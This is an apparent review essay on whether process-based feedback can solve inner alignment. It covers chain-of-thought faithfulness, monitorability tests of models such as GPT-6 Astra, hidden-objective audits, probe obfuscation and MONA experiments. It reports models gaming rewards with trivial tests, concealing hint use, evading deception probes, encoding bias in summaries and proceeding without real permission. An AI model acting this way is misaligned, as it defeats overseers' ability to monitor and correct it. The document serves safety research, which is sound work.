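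A system might gain a little influence or money without anyone noticing, do better at its task as a result and get a higher reward. Training would then make such behaviour more likely, and it could grow from there. Karnofsky's version of process-based feedback prevents this, because no rating depends on what followed from an action. Byrnes accepts this and says that the method "directly and straightforwardly mitigates outer misalignment", but he calls the argument that it also reduces inner misalignment "more speculative".

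If the training works as intended, the system cares only about how its next proposal would look in an audit. Byrnes compares it to someone who believes, before sending each email, that the world will end as soon as they press Send and that their boss will then judge the email. Any interest in the project's success has to come from the auditor. If the system is designing an airplane and proposes asking a supplier how it tempers its steel bolts, the auditor has to recognize that this proposal is useful and that a thousand or a million similar ones are not. Perfect ratings would make this distinction, but Byrnes doubts that real audits could, and he expects the method to make highly capable systems far less useful.

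Byrnes also doubts that the system would care only about the next audit. Auditors judge a proposal partly by what they think will follow from it. A system that predicts their ratings well therefore needs its own expectations about the future, and those expectations will correlate with the ratings it receives. He thinks the system will probably come to want some of those future events for their own sake.

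Byrnes concedes that training would remove these longer-term desires if they lowered the system's score in the next audit. But training strengthens them as long as they help the system score well. They may not conflict with good ratings until the system faces a very unfamiliar situation, such as a real opportunity to escape, and by then a bad rating would come too late. Correct ratings don't weaken this argument and may even strengthen it, because the more accurately auditors predict the future, the more closely their ratings follow what actually happens.

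Karnofsky thought that this kind of failure was noticeably less likely than the one his method prevents. He also suggested that misleading stand-in goals might be less of a problem under process-based supervision than under outcome-based supervision. Byrnes agreed that this was possible, but said it would only show that outcome-based supervision is even worse.

Byrnes's argument depends on his assumption that future systems will learn much as the human brain does, by reinforcement and with a learned model of the world. He warns that it might not hold for language models. The argument also depends on the system doing a lot of hidden thinking between steps. If the system did very little, he would stop worrying about sudden betrayals but would doubt that it could do much useful work. He prefers to intervene directly in a system's motivations, which is close to what Demski asks for. His post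 therefore counts against relying on ratings of proposals but has much less bearing on whole-process feedback.

### Low stakes

A low rating comes too late only if the damage is already irreversible. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano described the opposite case, a low-stakes situation, in which people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. The system can then keep learning while in use. It may do badly for a while when it meets a new kind of situation, but people rate what it did, training corrects it, and the total harm is small.

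In Christiano's formal version, the system makes T decisions. No single decision can change the expected value of the outcome by more than ρ. The delay k is the number of further decisions the system makes before a rating can affect it. The goal is that the system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, is no more than about

ρ × k × √T,

up to a constant factor. If each decision can cost at most $1 and the delay is 100 decisions, the bound for a million decisions is $100,000, or 10 cents each, taking the constant as 1. For 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or one cent each. But if a single decision can cost $10 million, the bound for 100 million decisions is $10 trillion, which is no reassurance at all.

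The argument for the bound begins by splitting the total loss into one part for each decision. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system gives output y at time t and behaves like an aligned system from then on. Let y_t be what the system actually does and y*_t what an aligned system would do. Since U_t assumes aligned behaviour after time t, U_t(y_t) is equal to U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). When we add up the differences, the terms in the middle cancel:

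Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)] = U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T)

The right-hand side is the total loss from using the real system instead of an aligned one. The left-hand side is a sum of losses on single decisions, so training that keeps those small also keeps the total loss small. If the ratings give the exact values of U_t, the standard theory of online learning (training on data as they arrive) gives the √T, but only for convex problems, in which the search can't get stuck in a local optimum.

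Neural networks don't meet that condition, so Christiano has only an informal argument for them. He says that whatever prevents training from finding the best network limits aligned and unaligned systems alike. Any satisfactory alignment method must also come with an explanation of why an aligned network isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is roughly what the bound requires.

Low stakes resolve several of the failures that correct ratings leave. Unrated situations soon get rated, and rare errors do little harm by definition. Hypotheses that attack the computer are also mostly excluded, because Christiano requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its training or seize resources. The search still rests on an informal argument.

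Christiano chose low stakes as a simpler problem to solve first and left catastrophes for later. He doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to great harm if things deteriorate in thousands of small ways that people don't understand. Perfect raters would understand them, so this danger arises only when ratings are imperfect.

High-stakes decisions remain an open problem. AISI notes that online training limits only the average loss, so individual errors can still occur. Some oversight methods are meant to ensure honesty in all but a small fraction of cases, and AISI asks whether designers can restrict what a system is able to do in the remaining cases. It also asks whether something like online training could work on actions a system is still considering. If so, the system would learn that an action was a catastrophic mistake before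 taking it.

### Where the inner problem lies

Christiano considers inner and outer alignment useful as intuitions but thinks they don't divide the problem cleanly enough for research. The 2021 comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* support his view, since several researchers who worked on inner alignment couldn't agree on what it was. What correct ratings would leave unsolved depends on how inner alignment is defined.

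John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that the objective, the training data and the prior (the learner's initial preferences among hypotheses) form a single unit. For example, swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the training data has the same effect as swapping them in the scoring rule. He therefore counted a bad objective, bad data and a bad prior all as outer alignment problems. If all three are right, the best-scoring hypothesis is good by definition, and only imperfect search can go wrong, especially when a hypothesis manipulates it. He would call only these search failures inner alignment problems.

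Wentworth's example is Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate other people's AI systems. Suppose somebody asks a system to predict what he will do, and he chooses his actions with the prediction in mind. A wrong prediction is useless, but if the prediction is right, he has controlled the system's answer and can influence whoever reads it. Wentworth thinks the real problem is that nobody has worked out what the system should do in such a case, even though the system also seems to contain a malign agent, its model of Dr Nefarious.

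Demski objected that training is seldom a search for the highest value of a well-defined objective. Researchers want a model that will do well on future data, but they can't measure that yet, so they optimize a substitute. They sometimes stop training early because a model with a slightly worse score on the substitute does better on new data. Demski therefore located the inner problem in how a learning algorithm fills in missing information, which depends on both the prior and the search.

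Hubinger also located the problem in the prior, but he meant the priors of the networks people actually train. He expected those priors to be malign even if an ideal prior over all programs turned out not to be. Demski said that in that case he would argue for giving up neural networks and approximating the ideal prior more directly, though he admitted that this would mean giving up a lot.

Shimi partly agreed with Wentworth. He wrote that the inner problem would disappear if people could choose the objective, data and prior so that only one hypothesis scored well and the search always found it. But this would be much the same as specifying the exact result they want, which they generally can't do. In his view, the inner problem exists because of this limitation.

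| | Where the inner problem lies | What correct ratings leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | imperfect search | the search, and an outer problem if the data or prior are wrong |
| Demski | how the algorithm fills in missing information | the prior and the search, unless ratings can change them |
| Hubinger | the inductive bias of real networks | that bias, unless training corrects it |
| Shimi | the limits of what people can specify | whatever the ratings fail to specify |

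Much of this is a dispute about words. Demski observed that everyone seemed to agree that the prior has to be right, and that the argument was over whether to call this an inner problem, an outer problem or both. Wentworth accepted that a problem could be both, but he preferred to call this one outer. He reasoned that people have to work out what they want in any case, and that doing so would fix the inner part, while fixing only the inner part would leave them with the wrong objective.

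But they also disagreed about whether the ordinary work of choosing a good objective would remove malign hypotheses from a prior, which Demski doubted. Statistics has good tools for checking that a learner's average error is low and falling, but malign hypotheses are dangerous because of single events, and he thought handling these would require new concepts. Researchers who adopted Wentworth's terms would still have to develop those concepts, as part of outer alignment.

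Demski and Hubinger agreed on where the problem lies but wanted different kinds of evidence. Hubinger thought a training process that defeats the known arguments for expecting malign hypotheses would be significant progress. Demski wanted a positive argument that such hypotheses are absent or very improbable, because refuting one account of how they arise leaves others. When a commenter objected that there must be some reason to expect them in the first place, Demski agreed that he had overstated his case and relied instead on his general argument that some malign hypotheses would score well in training.

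The 2020 claim that no separate inner problem remains is nearly true under Wentworth's definition, except for the search. But under that definition, outer alignment requires the right data and prior as well as correct ratings. Under Demski's own definition, the claim is true only if ratings change how the learner generalizes to what nobody has rated, as *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* calls for. Neither definition covers attacks on the computer, which Demski left for separate study.

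## What the rater must be able to see

A rater can judge reasoning correctly only if the rater can see it. Demski's argument therefore makes four demands on transparency:

1. The rater sees the computation that produced the answer, and not only a description of it.
2. The rater sees every part of the computation that could change the rating.
3. The rater can understand it.
4. All of this remains true after the learner has trained on the ratings.

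The CoinRun experimenters met only some of these demands when they read the critic's estimates. They could see and understand real computation, but they missed a part that mattered, the actor, which was pursuing a different goal.

A rater has to know which parts of a network are safe to ignore, but doesn't have to follow every multiplication. If a tool explains 95% of what a network computes, an instruction to behave differently after a certain date could be in the other 5%. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski sets a high standard. He wants people to judge thoughts "by their entire chain of origination", so the rater would need to see both a thought and the habits that led the learner to it.

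Training on ratings changes the network, so a tool that correctly interpreted its activity earlier in training may misinterpret it later.

Demski concedes that people can't yet see this much. He also told Byrnes that even perfect tools wouldn't settle how a learner should generalize from its ratings. For now, the two main ways to look at a language model's process are to read its chain of thought and to examine its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

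### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

A chain of thought is usually easy to understand, but it may not show the computation behind the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, while others were improper, such as an answer obtained through unauthorized access to a computer system.

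If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint appeared, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint, and corrected for chance switches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the improper hints, the figures were 20% and 29%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

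At these rates, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a model used a hint, and the model mentions hints 25% of the time when it uses them. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the model used it drops only to 43%. A rater who marks down every use the model mentions would miss three quarters of the uses.

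Training on outcomes at first made the model mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. The researchers also trained models in six environments that rewarded them for following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. If a rater thinks there is a 50% chance that such a model used a hint, seeing no mention of one lowers that estimate by about half a percentage point.

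However, a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. The experiment therefore provides much less evidence about tasks that a model can't complete without writing out intermediate steps, because some of the reasoning for those tasks has to happen in the text.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, compared what a model wrote with what they could trace inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

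A teacher rating that explanation would give it full marks, although the model had used another method. The model had learned to explain addition from texts that people wrote, and to do addition by whatever means predicted the right digits, so it may not have been hiding anything. It also gave the explanation after the answer, so this isn't strictly a chain of thought.

The same paper has examples where the written steps looked like ordinary working, and only traces of the network's activity showed whether the model had carried them out. When the model could do a calculation, such as a simple square root, the researchers found it carrying out the steps it wrote. When a problem called for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate, it wrote down a value, and the traces showed no sign that it had computed one. If the user also suggested that the final answer was 4, and the last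 step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model worked backward from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine.

### What newer models write down

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI has since built a set of tests for monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor, usually another language model, can detect properties of a model's behaviour from what it can observe. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading chains of thought can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone, but warns that this advantage may be fragile. In a later study of whether models can control their reasoning, OpenAI still described that reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

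OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that developers need to audit models in ways that go beyond reading what they write.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test. In the first, the researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change affected the answer. The second uses problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor predicts something about the output, such as whether a program cheats.

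The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. It didn't close in a test about patients' opinions on health questions or in one about destructive actions. In those two, the researchers' change did shift Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent reason in its chain of thought.

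This is the same failure Chen and colleagues found, in a much more capable model. It violates the requirement that a rater see the computation behind the answer. Each written step can be reasonable in itself, so careful reading wouldn't help, and rating the steps would reward the failure.

In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described its own as a way around the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a rater who believes Astra's description will still get the rating wrong.

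When the monitor saw only actions and final answers, it did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the test about patients' opinions, it did better because Astra's answers cited the added opinion more often, so on this point the answers were more informative than the reasoning before them. In some other tests, the apparent advantage came from the monitor's mistakes in judging GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitor could see everything, it generally did worse with Astra.

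Two further changes matter for process-based feedback. First, Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can do this way may be about ten times longer than before, measured by how long they take people. OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer a mode without reasoning, but if a model needs to write less reasoning, raters will have less to evaluate.

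The other change is that Astra can control what its chain of thought looks like. OpenAI measured this by taking ordinary test questions and adding instructions about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly.

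That answer can't have come from the sentences about the mug. The example shows that when the model can answer a question from memory, the text it writes can be unrelated to the computation that produces the answer. Models don't normally receive such instructions, so Astra's ordinary chains of thought may still contribute to its answers.

OpenAI doesn't yet know why control increased during reinforcement learning. The ability to work without a chain of thought increased too. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of the reward depended directly on the chain of thought. If so, written reasoning can become less reliable as evidence even when nobody rates it.

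Changes to the network's design could have a similar effect. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes a word. This alarmed several safety researchers, mainly because other companies might follow and go further, until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, called for an industry standard. OpenAI is quite confident that changes to Astra's architecture didn't cause its increased control over its chain of thought.

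Reading the chain of thought is still useful. The AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity challenges, where it often asked for permission to act. Sometimes it received only an automated message and went ahead anyway. In some of those cases, its chain of thought showed that it had recognized the message as automated. A rater who saw only the actions might have thought Astra had misunderstood the message.

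OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside text about something else. So a chain of thought seems most trustworthy on tasks that the model can't complete without one. There are fewer such tasks as models improve, and OpenAI expects that a few more declines like this one would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI has since tried to turn this concern into a rule. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds, the first of which depends on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the choice of first threshold to OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets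 harder as capabilities increase. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

### Finding a hidden objective

Activations are the real computation, so raters don't have to doubt whether they are genuine, as they do with written reasoning. Raters still have to find the parts that matter and understand them, which is difficult. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether people could do this.

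The researchers first gave a language model a wrong goal, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They trained it on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases, and it began to exploit the unrewarded ones too. This suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

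Four teams who knew nothing about the goal then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams had the model's weights and training data. They could use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into patterns that people can often label, search the data, and try prompts meant to expose the behaviour. All three found the hidden goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the goal.

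This result is encouraging for Demski, because an ordinary conversation didn't expose the goal but deeper access did. But it doesn't show how much of the success came from looking at activations. The training data contained documents about the biases the model was exploiting, and a team that found them had most of the answer. In CoinRun, no document explained what the agent would learn from its training levels, and there may be none for other goals that arise by accident.

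The teams also had a fault to find, and finding a fault is easier than confirming that a model has none. In Hubinger's scheme for relaxed adversarial training, the rater must confirm that a good model is good. Three days without a discovery would not be enough to confirm this, because the fourth team found nothing even though its model had a fault.

Even specialists have a patchy understanding of how models work. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases, which include the addition example, captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A rater could use such a trace to correct a particular habit, but could hardly rely on it to rule out every other habit.

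Continuous monitoring will probably use simpler tools, such as probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is uncertain about a claim. It can run on every response with little extra computation, but it detects only what its designers thought to look for. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as one of several alternatives to reading chains of thought.

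### Training on internal signals

An audit only examines a model, but Demski wants the learner to change in response to what raters find. A few researchers have started using internal signals as rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to find claims that a model had probably made up, and rewarded the model for correcting them. They applied this to a version of Gemma 3, an openly available model from Google. With the probes still running alongside it, the trained model was 58% less likely than the original to make things up, and did about as well as before on standard tests.

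This is a fairly strong form of process-based feedback, because the rating depends on what the network computes while it produces a claim. But it is far from whole-process feedback, because the probes cover only one property and the method doesn't rate how the model responds to being corrected.

A model that makes things up also has little to gain from deceiving the probe. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied a case where models had more to gain. They trained models on programming tasks where cheating on the tests earned a reward, and applied a penalty whenever a probe detected deception. Some models became honest, but others kept cheating in ways the probe didn't catch.

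The researchers got honest models when they combined a large penalty with a strict limit on how far training could move the model from its original behaviour. So training on internal signals can work, at least when the starting model is suitable and training changes it only a little. The limit protects the probe, but it also restricts what the model can learn, so developers who want a much more capable system may not accept it.

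They also found that probes could stop working even without any penalty, because ordinary training gradually changed the model's representations. So developers can't meet the demand that transparency survive training just by leaving their tools out of the reward. They would also have to recheck the probes during training, using examples where they already know whether the model is deceiving.

One way to keep a probe stable is to attach it to a frozen copy of the model that reads the same text. The copy doesn't change, so the probe's readings keep their meaning. But the probe now reads the copy's activations, so the rating no longer covers the computation of the model in training. If that model develops a new way of reasoning that leaves no trace in the text, a probe on the frozen copy can't detect it.

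### Rating the reasoning or relying on it

People can treat a chain of thought as work to rate or as evidence about the model, and the two uses conflict. A factory's accident log becomes less reliable evidence about safety if workers earn bonuses for reporting fewer accidents. Similarly, penalizing visible reasoning can make it reveal less about the model. Once ratings have shaped a chain of thought, a rater who finds nothing wrong with it can't be sure whether the model's reasoning improved or only the text did.

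For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought directly during reinforcement learning, as its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains. OpenAI repeated the point in its September 2026 guidelines for safer training, which recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Monitors can still read that reasoning and alert people, as long as their findings don't become part of the reward.

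The difference is harder to maintain than to state. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally had access to chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found the error with a new automated check, and its analyses showed no clear reduction in monitorability. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for the model Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models.

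Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's evidence before publication and mostly agreed with OpenAI in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added about deploying the models.

The remaining concern is the loss of remarks too rare for the standard tests to detect. The grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. If one in 1,000 of those contained a remark that revealed a bad goal, that would be 15 in every million runs overall. Such remarks could disappear from the model's reasoning without changing its monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance of this kind of loss at perhaps 3%.

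Redwood Research also distinguishes losing the ability to catch harmful actions from losing evidence that something is wrong with the model. A chain of thought might still show the model preparing a harmful action, even if it no longer mentions the goal behind it. Monitors could then stop the action, but researchers would have lost the evidence of a problem in the model. That loss is more serious for inner alignment because researchers are trying to correct the goal.

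The policy is a problem for Demski's proposal because OpenAI now keeps the chain of thought away from its graders, and that is the part of a language model's process that people can read most easily. If developers can't rate it safely, process-based feedback has to work through activations, which people understand much less well.

Leaving reasoning unrated also has a drawback, because it brings back the gap that process-based feedback is supposed to close. In the experiments with hints, training on outcomes alone did little to close that gap.

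Keeping graders away from the reasoning may also protect less than it seems. Redwood Research notes that rewards for outputs can also affect the chain of thought, and that new models often train on text from older ones and might inherit their habits. The reviewer considers it plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading. Astra's results support this view, since its control over its reasoning increased even though OpenAI found no significant direct grading.

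Ratings should do the most good where the model needs to write in order to think. If a model can't solve a long problem without intermediate steps, marking down a wrong step changes how it solves the problem, provided the rater judges the step correctly. A developer could rate the algebra but not what the model writes about its aims or the people overseeing it. Redwood Research expects training to affect different properties of a chain of thought at different speeds. Rating only the algebra therefore has some chance of working, but a test of one property is weak evidence about the others. OpenAI says it is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without giving models a reason to obscure their reasoning.

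Developers who have several ways of inspecting a model could train on some and reserve the others for checking. The auditing experiment gives this idea modest support. Marks and colleagues had trained their model to conceal its goal in conversation but not against sparse autoencoders, and the auditors got useful leads from the autoencoders.

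## What the rater must know

A rater who can see all of a learner's reasoning still has to know enough to judge it. Raters have judged reasoning best in school mathematics, where almost everything they need is on the page.

### Step ratings in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with whole-number answers. Raters saw each problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect.

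After removing unreliable labels, the researchers trained a process reward model on the remaining 9,856 step labels, which covered 1,560 solutions. They also trained an outcome reward model using only whether each solution's final answer was right.

Their systems wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and chose one by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model's scores. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people check 200 correctly answered problems per system for wrong steps. In one solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer.

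| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| from final answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| from written solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| from final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| from written solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| from written solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
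| from written solutions, then from the process reward model | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| from written solutions, then from the outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Models that learned only from final answers got nearly as many answers right as models that learned from written solutions, but more of their right answers rested on wrong steps. The figures in the last column are rough, so the small differences among the last four rows mean little. The 19.8%, for example, would be 7.9% if both raters had to object to a step and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

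Surprisingly, the outcome reward model did as well as the process reward model. Its predictions for individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but they matched only 77% of the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, so rewarding right answers also discourages wrong steps. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result. For example, a system that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction scores.

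In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of feedback on MATH, a harder set of problems. They collected 800,000 step labels, about 80 times as many as the DeepMind team. Process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision, and their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems.

Mathematical steps are unusually easy to rate because each one either follows from earlier ones or doesn't, whatever happens later. The DeepMind raters also had a reference solution to compare each step with. In computer chip design, by contrast, only an expert could rate the process step by step, although anyone with the right instruments can measure how much power the finished chip uses.

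Later work shows how much step ratings still depend on these advantages. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models simply prompted to criticize each step. *BioPRM* (2026), which extends step ratings to biology lab protocols, cites two benchmarks that also exposed limitations in learned step raters.

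According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most research is still about formal reasoning, where raters can check steps by logic. *PRO-Step* itself studies question answering with retrieved documents, where a rater must also check that the documents support each step. For systems that act in the world, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate this from the outcome. Ratings made this way depend on outcomes again.

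These experiments counted wrong answers and wrong steps, so they didn't measure inner alignment. A model that writes good steps on school problems could be pursuing correct answers, high ratings or something else, and its written steps may not be its real reasoning.

### Approval that looks ahead

Outside mathematics, a step is often good only because of what it makes possible later, so a rater who judges it in advance needs foresight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this foresight. This is the method whose effect on inner alignment Byrnes called speculative.

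Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. In a situation s, it favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with a rater's approval:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The rater has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A learner can still acquire long plans this way, but only plans whose steps look useful to the rater.

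In their main experiment, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A second, fixed model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of Gemini's tests that the code passed.

Suppose the rater gives 0.9 to both a set of ten varied tests and a set of ten trivial ones, and the model's code passes 60% of the varied tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the varied tests with 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and the trivial ones with 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so it reinforces the trivial tests more. MONA credits both with 0.9, so the model gets no extra reward for making its later work easier.

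The researchers used 649 of their 1,149 problems for training and ran each method ten times. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate tests that covered the whole problem.

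Both methods used the same ratings. Rating each step was therefore not enough to prevent the cheating, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the choice of tests with the reward for the code.

Another experiment shows why the approval mustn't depend on results. The model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

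Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than that by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. A monitor that penalized references to nationality rarely flagged these descriptions. Under MONA, the score stayed near 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference.

The researchers then had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The model in training learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, so the cheating returned even though training still optimized one step at a time.

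### What poor foresight costs

Farquhar and colleagues varied the rater's foresight in a simple game on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes. A game lasts at most 50 moves, so moves subtract at most half a point in total, which is less than the agent gains from the second box.

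The researchers calculated approval from how good each position was for an agent that pushes in only one box. They then added random errors to imitate a rater with poor foresight. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in one box, while agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera. When MONA training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent learned to stop blocking it.

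Errors in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable. It could make up for them by optimizing over more steps, and even when the errors were large, some number of steps gave good results without cheating. But designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps a cheating strategy takes, so they couldn't be sure of choosing a safe number.

Without approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps before it could solve the task, but it avoided the cheating strategy better than an agent with very inaccurate approval. A rater with little foresight can therefore be worse for safety than no rater.

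The researchers also proved that a learner trained perfectly with MONA does at least as well as an expert, if the approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do after each action. The learner can do better than the expert, but it may still miss strategies the expert couldn't carry out. Suppose an expert Go player would win 40% of games after move A and 55% after move B, while a much stronger player would win 70% after move A. A learner trained on the expert's approval chooses B, because the expert can't see how to exploit A.

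In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that top players took for a blunder and only later recognized as brilliant. A MONA learner would probably have had little chance of discovering that move, because raters wouldn't have approved of it. The rules of Go settle who won, so limiting a learner to moves that people understand only makes it lose more games. In the programming experiment, where the measure of success was flawed, the same limit produced better code.

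Some step ratings impose a similar limit. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains step raters for several subjects, count a correct step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. A learner trained on such labels should keep to steps that people can easily check, and so avoid some correct ones.

MONA removes a reason to cheat over several steps, but doesn't guarantee that a learner won't. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model that acquired a "character" from other training might cheat even if MONA doesn't reward it. MONA also can't prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have copied the expected answers from its tests into its code. A rater who understands the step can penalize this, but one who lacks a relevant fact may approve it.

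### When the learner knows more than the rater

Suppose a learner advises a doctor as follows:

1. The patient has a bacterial chest infection.
2. Clarithromycin, an antibiotic, can treat such infections.
3. The patient isn't allergic to clarithromycin.
4. The doctor should therefore prescribe clarithromycin.

The patient also takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can cause severe muscle damage in combination with clarithromycin. A rater who knows about this combination would reject the last of the four steps, although the first three are true, while one who doesn't would approve them all.

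The learner may not have known about the danger, or it may have known and left it out because raters prefer simple recommendations. It writes the same four steps in both cases, and the advice is equally bad, but only in the second case does the learner have a wrong goal. With access to the whole process, a rater might see that learner consider the combination and drop it. The rater would then find out about the danger from the learner.

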